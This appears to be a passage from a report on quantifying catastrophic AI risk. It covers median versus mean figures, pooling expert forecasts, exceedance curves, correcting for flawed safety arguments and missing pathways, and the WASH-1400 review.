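In the earlier example, the probability of each of the five pathways had a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.2 per cent a year and a 95th percentile of 2 per cent. In the extreme case of fully shared uncertainty, one unknown fact, such as how well the tests measured the system's abilities, determines all five probabilities. If one pathway's probability is 2 per cent, the others are also 2 per cent. Given this shared probability p, the pathways open independently of one another, so the probability that at least one opens in a year is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

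The table compares this with the case in which the errors in the five estimates are unrelated. The figures for unrelated errors are approximate.

| Total yearly risk | Errors fully shared | Errors unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% | About 1.9% |
| Mean | About 2.5% | About 2.6% |
| 95th percentile | 9.6% | About 7% |
| Chance that the total is above 0.5% | 69% | About 97% |
| Chance that the total is above 10% | 5% | About 2% |

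The means are slightly below the 2.7 per cent found earlier by simple addition, because addition counts a year with two catastrophes twice. Sharing the errors hardly changes the mean, but it makes both very low and very high totals more likely. With unrelated errors, at least one of the five probabilities is usually well above its median, which raises the total. With shared errors, all five can be low together, and the system has a 31 per cent chance of being within the developer's tolerance of 0.5 per cent. The chance that all five pathways are above 2 per cent is also higher, at 5 per cent with shared errors compared with about 3 in 10 million with unrelated ones.

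An assessor who wrongly treats the errors as unrelated would therefore underestimate both the chance that the system meets its tolerance and the chance that it is extremely dangerous. The correct figures probably lie between the two columns, since assessors often use different evidence for cyberattacks and pathogens but rely on the same judgement about how capable the system is.

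## Choosing which number to report

If the errors in its five estimates are fully shared, the five-pathway system's yearly risk has a median of 1.0 per cent, a mean of about 2.5 per cent and a 95th percentile of 9.6 per cent. An assessor could truthfully report any of these figures, and the choice affects how far the system appears to exceed the developer's tolerance of 0.5 per cent.

### What each figure is for

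A decision-maker can use the median to judge which side of a threshold the true risk probably lies on, but not how far from the threshold it might be. If the values in the worst 5% of the distribution were ten times higher, the median would stay the same.

The mean is the right figure for a bet on whether a catastrophe will happen next year. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe next year is then the mean of the two, 2.55 per cent.

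People use high percentiles when they need to prepare for a bad case. Hydrologists, for example, describe floods by return period, as the US National Academies explain. A 100-year flood has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year.

To report an exceedance probability, the assessor instead fixes a level that matters, such as the tolerance, and estimates how likely the true value is to be above it.

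The table's last column shows how much the developer would have to reduce the risk on every pathway to meet the tolerance, if the relative uncertainty stayed the same.

| Figure | Five-pathway system | Question it answers | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% | Is the risk more likely to be above or below this? | 2 times |
| Mean | About 2.5% | How likely is a catastrophe next year? | About 5 times |
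| 95th percentile | 9.6% | How high could the risk plausibly be? | 20 times |
| Chance of exceeding 0.5% | About 69% | How likely is it that the system breaks the limit? | 20 times, to bring the chance down to 5% |

A regulator who sets a tolerance of 0.5 per cent without saying which summary statistic it applies to leaves the required level of safety uncertain by a factor of ten.

### Why medians don't add up

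Suppose each of five pathways has a 40 per cent chance of carrying a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and otherwise carries none. The median risk of each pathway is zero, so the medians add up to zero. But if the pathways are independent, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous, and the median total risk is 2 per cent.

The means do add up. Each pathway has a mean of 0.4 per cent, and the total has a mean of 2 per cent. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, no matter how the parts depend on one another.

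In the five-pathway system, adding the medians gives the correct median for the total when the errors are fully shared, because all five pathways are then at their medians together, and five times 0.2 per cent is 1.0 per cent. When the errors are unrelated, the median of the total is about 1.9 per cent, so adding the medians would give roughly half the correct figure. The means add up to 2.7 expected catastrophes per hundred years in both cases.

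Calling a median an "expected" value can have a similar effect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by individual terrorists. It multiplies the number of people able to make a virus, the share who would try, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Its baseline is 2,000 "expected deaths" a year, with a 90 per cent range from 146 to 35,000. The 2,000 is the median of the simulations, though "expected deaths" would normally refer to the mean. If the results are roughly lognormal, the mean is about 8,000.

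The choice between the median and the mean could affect a decision. Righetti also considers AI systems that can coach people with a science degree through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The median then rises to 14,000 deaths a year. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, and takes this to be the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. On the same lognormal assumption, the mean rises by about 50,000 deaths. At the same value per death, that is more than $400 billion, well past the threshold.

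### Risk as a curve

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to expressing risk as any single figure, including the mean. They defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences are. Multiplying probability by consequence equates a likely small accident with an unlikely large one, though they considered the two "clearly not the same thing at all".

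TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, part of an online textbook, gives the example of a system with a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of one that kills 100. Each accident contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, so the mean is 0.2. The median and 95th percentile are both zero, because no accident happens in 98.9 per cent of years. Reporting the 95th percentile of yearly deaths would therefore hide both accidents.

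An exceedance curve keeps them by plotting the exceedance probability for every level of harm. In this example, the chance of more than 5 deaths in a year is 1.1 per cent, the chance of more than 50 is 0.1 per cent, and the chance of more than 500 is zero. Engineers use such curves widely, under several names. The US Army Corps of Engineers plots them for dams and levees, and its *Risk Analysis Results* lists "F-N curve", "survival function" and "Farmer's diagram" as alternative names. The National Academies' *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), about a nuclear waste site, calls the same curve a "complementary cumulative distribution function".

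One curve is enough only if the assessor knows how often each accident happens. To represent uncertainty about these frequencies, Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency from probability. Frequency is how often an event would occur if the same situation were repeated many times, while probability is a degree of belief. An assessor who is unsure of the frequencies draws a family of curves, each labelled with a level of confidence. For the 90 per cent curve, for example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that harm above a given level occurs no more often than the curve shows.

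The five-pathway system has only one level of harm, a catastrophe, so its family of curves reduces to the range of possible yearly risks in the table. Kaplan and Garrick point out that averaging the curves at any level of harm gives the ordinary probability of exceeding that level. The chance of a catastrophe next year is therefore the mean, 2.5 per cent, even though the true frequency is probably lower.

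A percentile can therefore describe either chance variation from year to year or uncertainty about the underlying frequency. TU Delft's 95th percentile is the first kind, calculated for a system whose accident rates are known exactly. The 9.6 per cent for the five-pathway system is the second kind, because nobody knows the true rate. A reader who sees "95th percentile" without an explanation could easily confuse the two.

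Curves are hard to compare when they cross. One design might have more small accidents and the other more large ones, so neither is simply safer. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a decision-maker can assign a value to each level of harm and reduce each curve to a single number, but warn that this discards a great deal of information. However, a decision-maker who compares the curves by eye still has to weigh small accidents against large ones, and does so less openly.

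### What surveys of experts report

Experts' estimates of AI risk usually reach the public as medians. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. They asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

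The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. It was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4 per cent with protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the company SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the figure to quote was then 1.5 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent.

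The institute's summary gives a confidence interval for each median. The interval shows how precisely the survey estimated the median, so it would narrow as more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as much. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent compares two medians, so the typical expert did not necessarily expect a fivefold increase.

A later survey by the institute does report the spread. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter were at or above 1 per cent. Every answer in the top quarter was therefore at least 200 times every answer in the bottom quarter.

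Parry and colleagues then told the participants the result of a trial in which language models from mid-2025 had not helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, they gave a median of 0.7 per cent. Their answers were also much closer together than before, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some of them may simply have moved towards the group.

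For the risk of human extinction from AI, reporting the mean instead of the median can roughly triple the estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the answers of 1,321 AI researchers, which had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The paper also reports AI models' answers to the same question, which had a mean and median of about 10 per cent and far less spread. The models' close agreement makes their answers easier to summarise, but it is weak evidence that they are right, since language models tend to share mistakes.

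### Arithmetic or geometric averages

Someone who wants one probability from a group of experts has to pool their answers. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The assessor then converts the pooled odds back into a probability. If three forecasters gave 0.005, 0.3 and 1 per cent, matching the lower quartile, median and upper quartile found by Parry and colleagues, the arithmetic mean would be 0.44 per cent and the geometric mean of odds would give 0.11 per cent.

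Each method is sensitive to a different kind of outlier. If the lowest forecaster switched to 0.00005 per cent, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric result would fall by a factor of nearly five. If the highest forecaster switched to 30 per cent, the arithmetic mean would rise to 10 per cent, while the geometric result would rise only to 0.4 per cent.

The best-known dispute over pooling in AI risk is about *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that Froolow, a health economist, wrote in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. The fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk, and an estimate below 3 per cent would have counted as a major change.

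Froolow surveyed 42 people on the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain. Repeatedly drawing one answer for each step and multiplying them produced thousands of synthetic forecasts of the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. About a third of the forecasts were below 1 per cent, and 7.6 per cent of them were above 35 per cent. The headline estimate, based on the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6 per cent, while the arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65 per cent.

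The headline figure is low partly because of the order of the steps. In an earlier draft, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow averaged the answers to each question and then multiplied the averages, which gave 18.7 per cent. One very low answer is enough to make a whole product low, and a geometric mean gives low products a lot of weight. Each synthetic forecast can also combine answers from several people, so it may represent a view that none of them held.

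One critic pointed out that Froolow's own distribution rules out an overall probability of 1.6 per cent. It gives a 7.6 per cent chance that the risk is above 35 per cent, which alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 per cent, to the overall probability.

Another critic, who worked at the foundation behind the fund, gave the example of a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is either 1 or 49 per cent, each equally likely, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Your overall chance is 25 per cent, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent, so anyone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

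The same critic agreed that geometric pooling can be reasonable for the earlier task of combining several forecasters' opinions into one belief. If the forecasters have all seen the same evidence and their odds are off by random factors, those factors tend to cancel when the odds are multiplied, whereas the arithmetic mean would give too much weight to whoever erred upwards. But this works only if the errors are random. If the forecasters disagree because they hold different theories about AI, one of which is right, the arithmetic mean is better because it keeps the possibility that the most worried forecaster is correct.

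Once the assessor has expressed their belief as a distribution, the probability to act on is that distribution's arithmetic mean. Froolow applied the geometric mean at this later stage too. For a lognormal distribution, the geometric mean equals the median, so it leaves out the contribution of the long upper tail.

Froolow answered that the choice of average mattered less than the distribution itself. If a bad electrician had wired some of the houses in a neighbourhood, those houses might have a 50 per cent chance of fire each year and the others 1 per cent. The average might be 10 per cent, but no house would have that risk, and an owner would do better to find out who did the wiring than to insure against the average.

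This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't lower the average. A critic added that a 10 per cent risk can be split in many ways, for example into equal chances of a 1 per cent risk and a 19 per cent risk, and that a split is useful only if it is based on something people can learn or change. The quality of the tests meets that condition in the five-pathway system. A better test could save the developer from withdrawing a safe product, or show that the risk is several times the tolerance.

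*Dissolving AI Risk* also took the chain of steps as given. Critics thought the same method would have produced a much higher figure with a model like Soares's, which has many separate routes to disaster. Froolow agreed that uncertainty about the model itself needed its own analysis.

Groups that pool whole distributions face a similar choice. Righetti had six experts and five forecasters review the bioterrorism model, and took separate medians of their 5th percentiles, central estimates and 95th percentiles, so one reviewer with a very high 95th percentile has little effect on the result. Murray and colleagues instead use a mixture, which keeps one expert's belief in a disaster in the tail of the total. This makes the mixture the safer choice for catastrophic risk, although one careless answer can dominate the mean.

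### Expected harm or a limit on the tail

A regulator can set a numerical limit on either the expected harm or the probability of exceeding some level of harm. Murray and colleagues favour thresholds in expected harm, which they think people could agree on more easily than limits on what a model can do. A regulator can also add up expected harm across pathways and companies, as the FAA does with expected casualties across hazards, and compare it directly with a system's benefits.

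Kaplan and Garrick identified the weakness of expected harm, which is that it can be the same for frequent small losses and rare catastrophic ones. A technology that kills 1,000 people every year has the same expected harm as one with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion, although a society could survive the first indefinitely and might never recover from the second.

An exceedance limit caps the probability of a large disaster, for instance by requiring that the chance of more than 100,000 deaths in a year stay below 0.1 per cent. But it doesn't distinguish between disasters above the threshold, so an epidemic with 200,000 deaths counts the same as one with 200 million. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting several limits, with lower probabilities for greater harms. Exceedance probabilities for separate systems also can't simply be added to get the probability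 for all of them together. If two systems each cause 60,000 deaths in the same year, neither passes the 100,000 threshold alone, but their combined total does.

Both kinds of limit become unreliable when the tail estimate rests almost entirely on judgement. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic would kill once it had taken off, based on historical records and forecasts. Most of the averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the expected deaths therefore came from the largest epidemics, for which there is the least evidence. The forecasters, especially the subject experts, also thought human action was much less likely to cause such epidemics than the historical pattern suggested.

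A limit on the chance of more than 100 million deaths would depend entirely on this disputed part of the curve. A limit at 100,000 deaths would rest on better evidence, but a system could meet it and still have an intolerable chance of causing far more deaths. An assessor can at least show the problem by reporting the expected harm twice, with and without the range that has no data.

Kaplan and Garrick doubted that any fixed limit could settle whether a risk is acceptable. They thought people accept a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if they could get the same benefits more safely. This is persuasive when one decision-maker takes the risk and gets the benefits, but less so for AI, where a company collects much of the benefit and people who never agreed to the risk may bear the harm. That is a reason for a regulator to set a limit in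 advance.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the event in question seems. Such requirements are useful for the extreme tail because nobody has to estimate how likely the event is. Touzet and colleagues would like AI developers to meet similar requirements for the most severe harms, but they acknowledge that today's models are too opaque for such strong guarantees.

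## Allowing for missing pathways and a mistaken argument

The figure of 2.5 per cent a year for the five-pathway system is the chance of a catastrophe if the assessor found every pathway, described the uncertainty sensibly and got the arithmetic right. Reporting a range or a high percentile doesn't remove these conditions, because the assessor calculates those from the same pathways and curves.

### Correcting for a mistaken argument

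Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include the possibility of a mistake. They call an argument sound if its theories and models are accurate enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. A catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it isn't, so the total probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe, if sound) + P(unsound) × P(catastrophe, if unsound)

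A risk report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, and the argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If the chance of a catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's own figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an equivalent formula, which they take from a 2018 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency:

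R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here P(ok) is confidence in the safety argument, R(ok) is the risk according to the argument, and R(not ok) is an estimate of the risk without that argument. R can be any average measure of risk, such as expected deaths. The formula combines confidence in a claim with the probability of harm.

### When the correction matters

Suppose a developer assesses the yearly risk from a system at 1 in 100,000 and has 99 per cent confidence in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the developer thinks the risk is 1 per cent. The corrected risk is

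(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000, which is 11 times the assessed risk. For the five-pathway system, suppose confidence is only 95 per cent and the risk is 10 per cent if the assessment is wrong:

(0.95 × 2.5%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 2.9%

The assumptions about a mistake are much more pessimistic here, but the total rises by only 15 per cent. The table applies the first developer's assumptions (99 per cent confidence in the argument, and a 1 per cent risk if the argument is mistaken) to a range of assessed risks.

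| Assessed yearly risk | Corrected yearly risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 9,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 920 | 1.09 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None |

Under these assumptions the corrected risk can't fall below 1 in 10,000, however low the assessed risk is. If the developer added safeguards until the assessed risk was one in a billion, the corrected risk would fall by only 9 per cent, unless the safeguards also helped if the argument was wrong. Raising confidence in the argument from 99 to 99.9 per cent, without adding safeguards, would reduce the corrected risk to about 1 in 50,000.

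A mistake can also make a risk look too high. If the five-pathway system's risk were only 0.1 per cent whenever the assessment was wrong, the correction would lower the total from 2.5 to 2.4 per cent. Ord and colleagues accept this point, arguing that doubt raises a very low estimate, because almost any other value would be higher, and similarly lowers a very high one.

Assessors also have to avoid counting the same doubt twice. The five-pathway estimate already has a wide distribution, partly because the tests may have mismeasured the system's abilities. If possible mismeasurement is also the main reason for the 5 per cent doubt about the assessment, the correction counts it again. The 5 per cent should cover only mistakes that the distributions leave out.

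### Choosing the two inputs

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound from its three parts:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

They give historical examples of a flawed theory, a flawed model and a flawed calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In an AI assessment, the theory might be that test scores reflect the ability to do harm, and the model might be the list of pathways and the links between them. Probabilities of 98, 97 and 99 per cent that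 the theory, model and calculation are sound would give 94 per cent for the whole argument.

Records of past mistakes give a rough idea of how often arguments are wrong. A study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. One analysis of a particle collider in New York used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Even if the chance of a mistake at each step were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the analysis's upper bound on the annual risk.

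An assessor's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether they are right. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. The participants were not experts judging their own field, so the figure doesn't apply directly to assessors. But if the first developer's 99 per cent confidence should have been 73 per cent, the corrected risk would be about 1 in 370.

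The risk if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate, because a mistaken argument can still have a true conclusion. In 2005, after the New York collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if it hadn't survived, no one would be alive to observe that. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

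The track record of similar systems can supply a starting estimate of risk. Slovic and colleagues reported that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when their reservoirs were first filled. An engineer who lost all faith in the safety argument for a particular dam could fall back on that figure, but frontier AI has no such record.

A safety case can also include a second, weaker claim. The engineer in Strigini's talk did this by backing up a figure of one in ten million with one in ten thousand. With 99 per cent confidence in the stronger claim and certainty about the weaker one, the corrected risk is about 1 in 900,000, which is 11 times the stronger claim but far below the weaker one. The weaker claim is useful only if it doesn't depend on the assumptions that, if false, would make the stronger one fail.

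### Whether the inputs are too arbitrary

Critics can object that the correction replaces a calculated risk with a guess. In the first developer's case, 91 per cent of the corrected risk comes from two numbers that nobody measured. If the developer had assumed a 10 per cent risk after a mistake instead of 1 per cent, the corrected risk would have been about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 9,000.

This is a good reason not to publish "1 in 9,000" as a finding, but it doesn't justify going back to 1 in 100,000, because an assessor who leaves out the correction is also guessing that the second part of the formula is close to zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the choices.

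An assessor can avoid much of the guesswork by working backwards from the highest tolerable risk. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument times the chance of disaster given a flaw must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought this was too bold to assume without a supporting argument.

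*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who had analysed the danger, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Such a low estimate adds almost nothing to the case for safety, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

The same method turns the first developer's guess into a claim that others can challenge. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer has to show that the risk would be below 0.9 per cent if the argument failed. With only 95 per cent confidence in the argument, that risk would have to be below about 0.2 per cent. A developer who cannot put any limit on the risk if the argument fails would need more than 99.99 per cent confidence in it, far beyond what Barrett and colleagues thought achievable for AI safety cases.

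Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers more simply that the probabilities people claim for AI risk are very far from tiny. That is true of many survey answers, but a developer whose safety case claims a risk as small as 1 in 100,000 does need the correction.

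Ord and colleagues consider the case where there is a 90 per cent chance that their correction is mistaken and people should take reports at face value. In the one-in-a-billion example, the estimate would then be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### How people overlook missing branches

A missing pathway is one of the most likely flaws in a risk assessment, and it always makes the total too low. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. The workshop participants had the same concern when they described AI risk models as lower bounds.

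In experiments published in 1978, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people notice such gaps. They gave students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. One group of 93 saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

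Students who noticed what was missing should have moved the missing share into "all other problems". The table shows how much of it they moved, along with the results for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
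| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students whose tree omitted the starting system, ignition and mischief moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other" and gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. That result is more worrying for risk assessment because it concerns the total likelihood of failure, not just how people divide it among causes.

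Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but in their figures the mechanics did a little better than that. They moved about 40 per cent of the missing share, more than twice as much as students who saw the same shortened tree. The groups of mechanics were small. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

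*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested why people underestimate the "all other" category in another experiment. They did so mainly because they judged by the causes that came easily to mind, and uncertainty about which category a cause belonged in made the underestimate worse. A contributor to the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that the finding applies equally to the diagrams in safety cases and to independent experts who review them. If so, an outside reviewer who starts from the developer's diagram may miss much of what the developer missed.

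### How longer lists can inflate a total

Listing more pathways to avoid missing any can make the risk estimate too high. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, not of the events themselves. "Unpacking" a description into specific possibilities generally makes the event seem more likely, even though the event is the same. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more probable than "death from an accident".

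Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 per cent on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. The longer list probably helped here by reminding doctors of real possibilities.

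In another of their experiments, a longer list clearly made the total too high. Each of 52 expert physicians estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient: dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living between one and ten years, or living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the averages should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164. When one group of medical students estimated the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay and another group estimated the probability of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99 per cent.

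AI developers often have separate teams for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, much like physicians who each judge one outcome. If five teams overstated their pathways in the same proportion as the physicians did, a reported total of 1.0 per cent a year should be 0.6 per cent. This error would be harder to notice than the physicians' error, because their total was impossible and a total of 1.0 per cent looks reasonable.

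The inflation could partly cancel the effect of missing pathways, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size. An assessor can also inflate confidence in safety by describing twenty ways to stop an attack and only one way for it to succeed. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which for a safety case would mean describing the routes to failure as fully as the safeguards. It may also help to ask how many of 1,000 similar systems would cause a catastrophe in a year, because *Support Theory* reports that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies.

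### Looking for gaps and mistakes

Assessors are more likely to find missing pathways if they search by a fixed procedure than if they start from familiar scenarios. In the PRA for AI framework that Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forwards from the system's characteristics to possible harms, and backwards from each kind of harm to its possible causes. Outside reviewers could add to the search by writing their own list of pathways before they see the developer's.

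Some pathways will still be missing, so the total needs an entry for "other". Anthropic's August misalignment chapter has one, though without a number. An assessor who thinks that a share s of the whole risk comes from unlisted pathways can calculate

total risk ≈ risk from listed pathways / (1 − s)

If the listed pathways come to 2.5 per cent and s is 14 per cent, as the first group of students estimated for cars, the total is 2.9 per cent. If s is 47 per cent, the share they should have given, the total is 4.7 per cent. Nobody knows the right share for AI, but the experiments suggest that an assessor's first guess will be too low. Once the total includes "other", the doubt about the argument should no longer cover missing pathways.

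Bloomfield and Rushby treat an unknown or missing part of a case as a residual concern, and the developer must show that its likelihood, combined with its worst consequences, stays below a threshold. They add that many minor concerns can together be serious, so ten might be acceptable but not a hundred. It is hard to see how a developer could show that the worst consequences of an unidentified catastrophic pathway were small. The developer would have to rely on the likelihood being low, and people judge that likelihood badly.

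Reviewers can reduce the chance of a mistake in the rest of the argument by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Ord and colleagues suggest giving this job to a "red" team that tries to demonstrate a danger, while a "blue" team tries to assess the risk objectively. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise the estimates over several rounds. Ord and colleagues also want other people to repeat the calculations independently, which they consider the most effective way to remove many kinds of error. Repeating the calculations catches slips in arithmetic or code, but it won't reveal a missing pathway if everyone works from the same incomplete list.

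A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route offers more protection. The safety analysis for the Geneva collider used three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one failed. The first was that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and similar black holes from natural collisions would already have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If that argument also failed, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or natural ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

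Suppose the first developer finds a second argument for a risk of 1 in 100,000, also with 99 per cent confidence. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the corrected risk falls from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 91,000. If half of each argument's doubt comes from a shared source, such as the same unrealistic test, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5 per cent under the beta-factor formula, and the corrected risk is about 1 in 17,000. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the second argument using different evidence, and preferably different people, from the first.

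## Checking combined estimates against what happened

When an assessment is in doubt, the true risk could be higher or lower than the assessor thinks. Engineers in other fields have been combining component estimates for decades, and some of their totals are now old enough to compare with what happened. These comparisons are not clear-cut, because people disagree about which events to count and whether the record of old machines is much use for judging new ones.

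### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) used fault trees to calculate how likely a nuclear reactor's core was to melt. It estimated how often individual parts fail, added up the probabilities of the combinations that would cause a meltdown, and arrived at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some officials wanted to use the work to prove that reactors were safe. The study's executive summary presented the low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data justified.

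The NRC asked outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions. The analysts had dealt poorly with common causes and might have missed some accident sequences, which would make the figure too low. But they had also chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit and ignored operators' ability to improvise, as staff did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, which would make it too high. The reviewers were certain only that the error bands were too narrow, and they couldn't say by how much.

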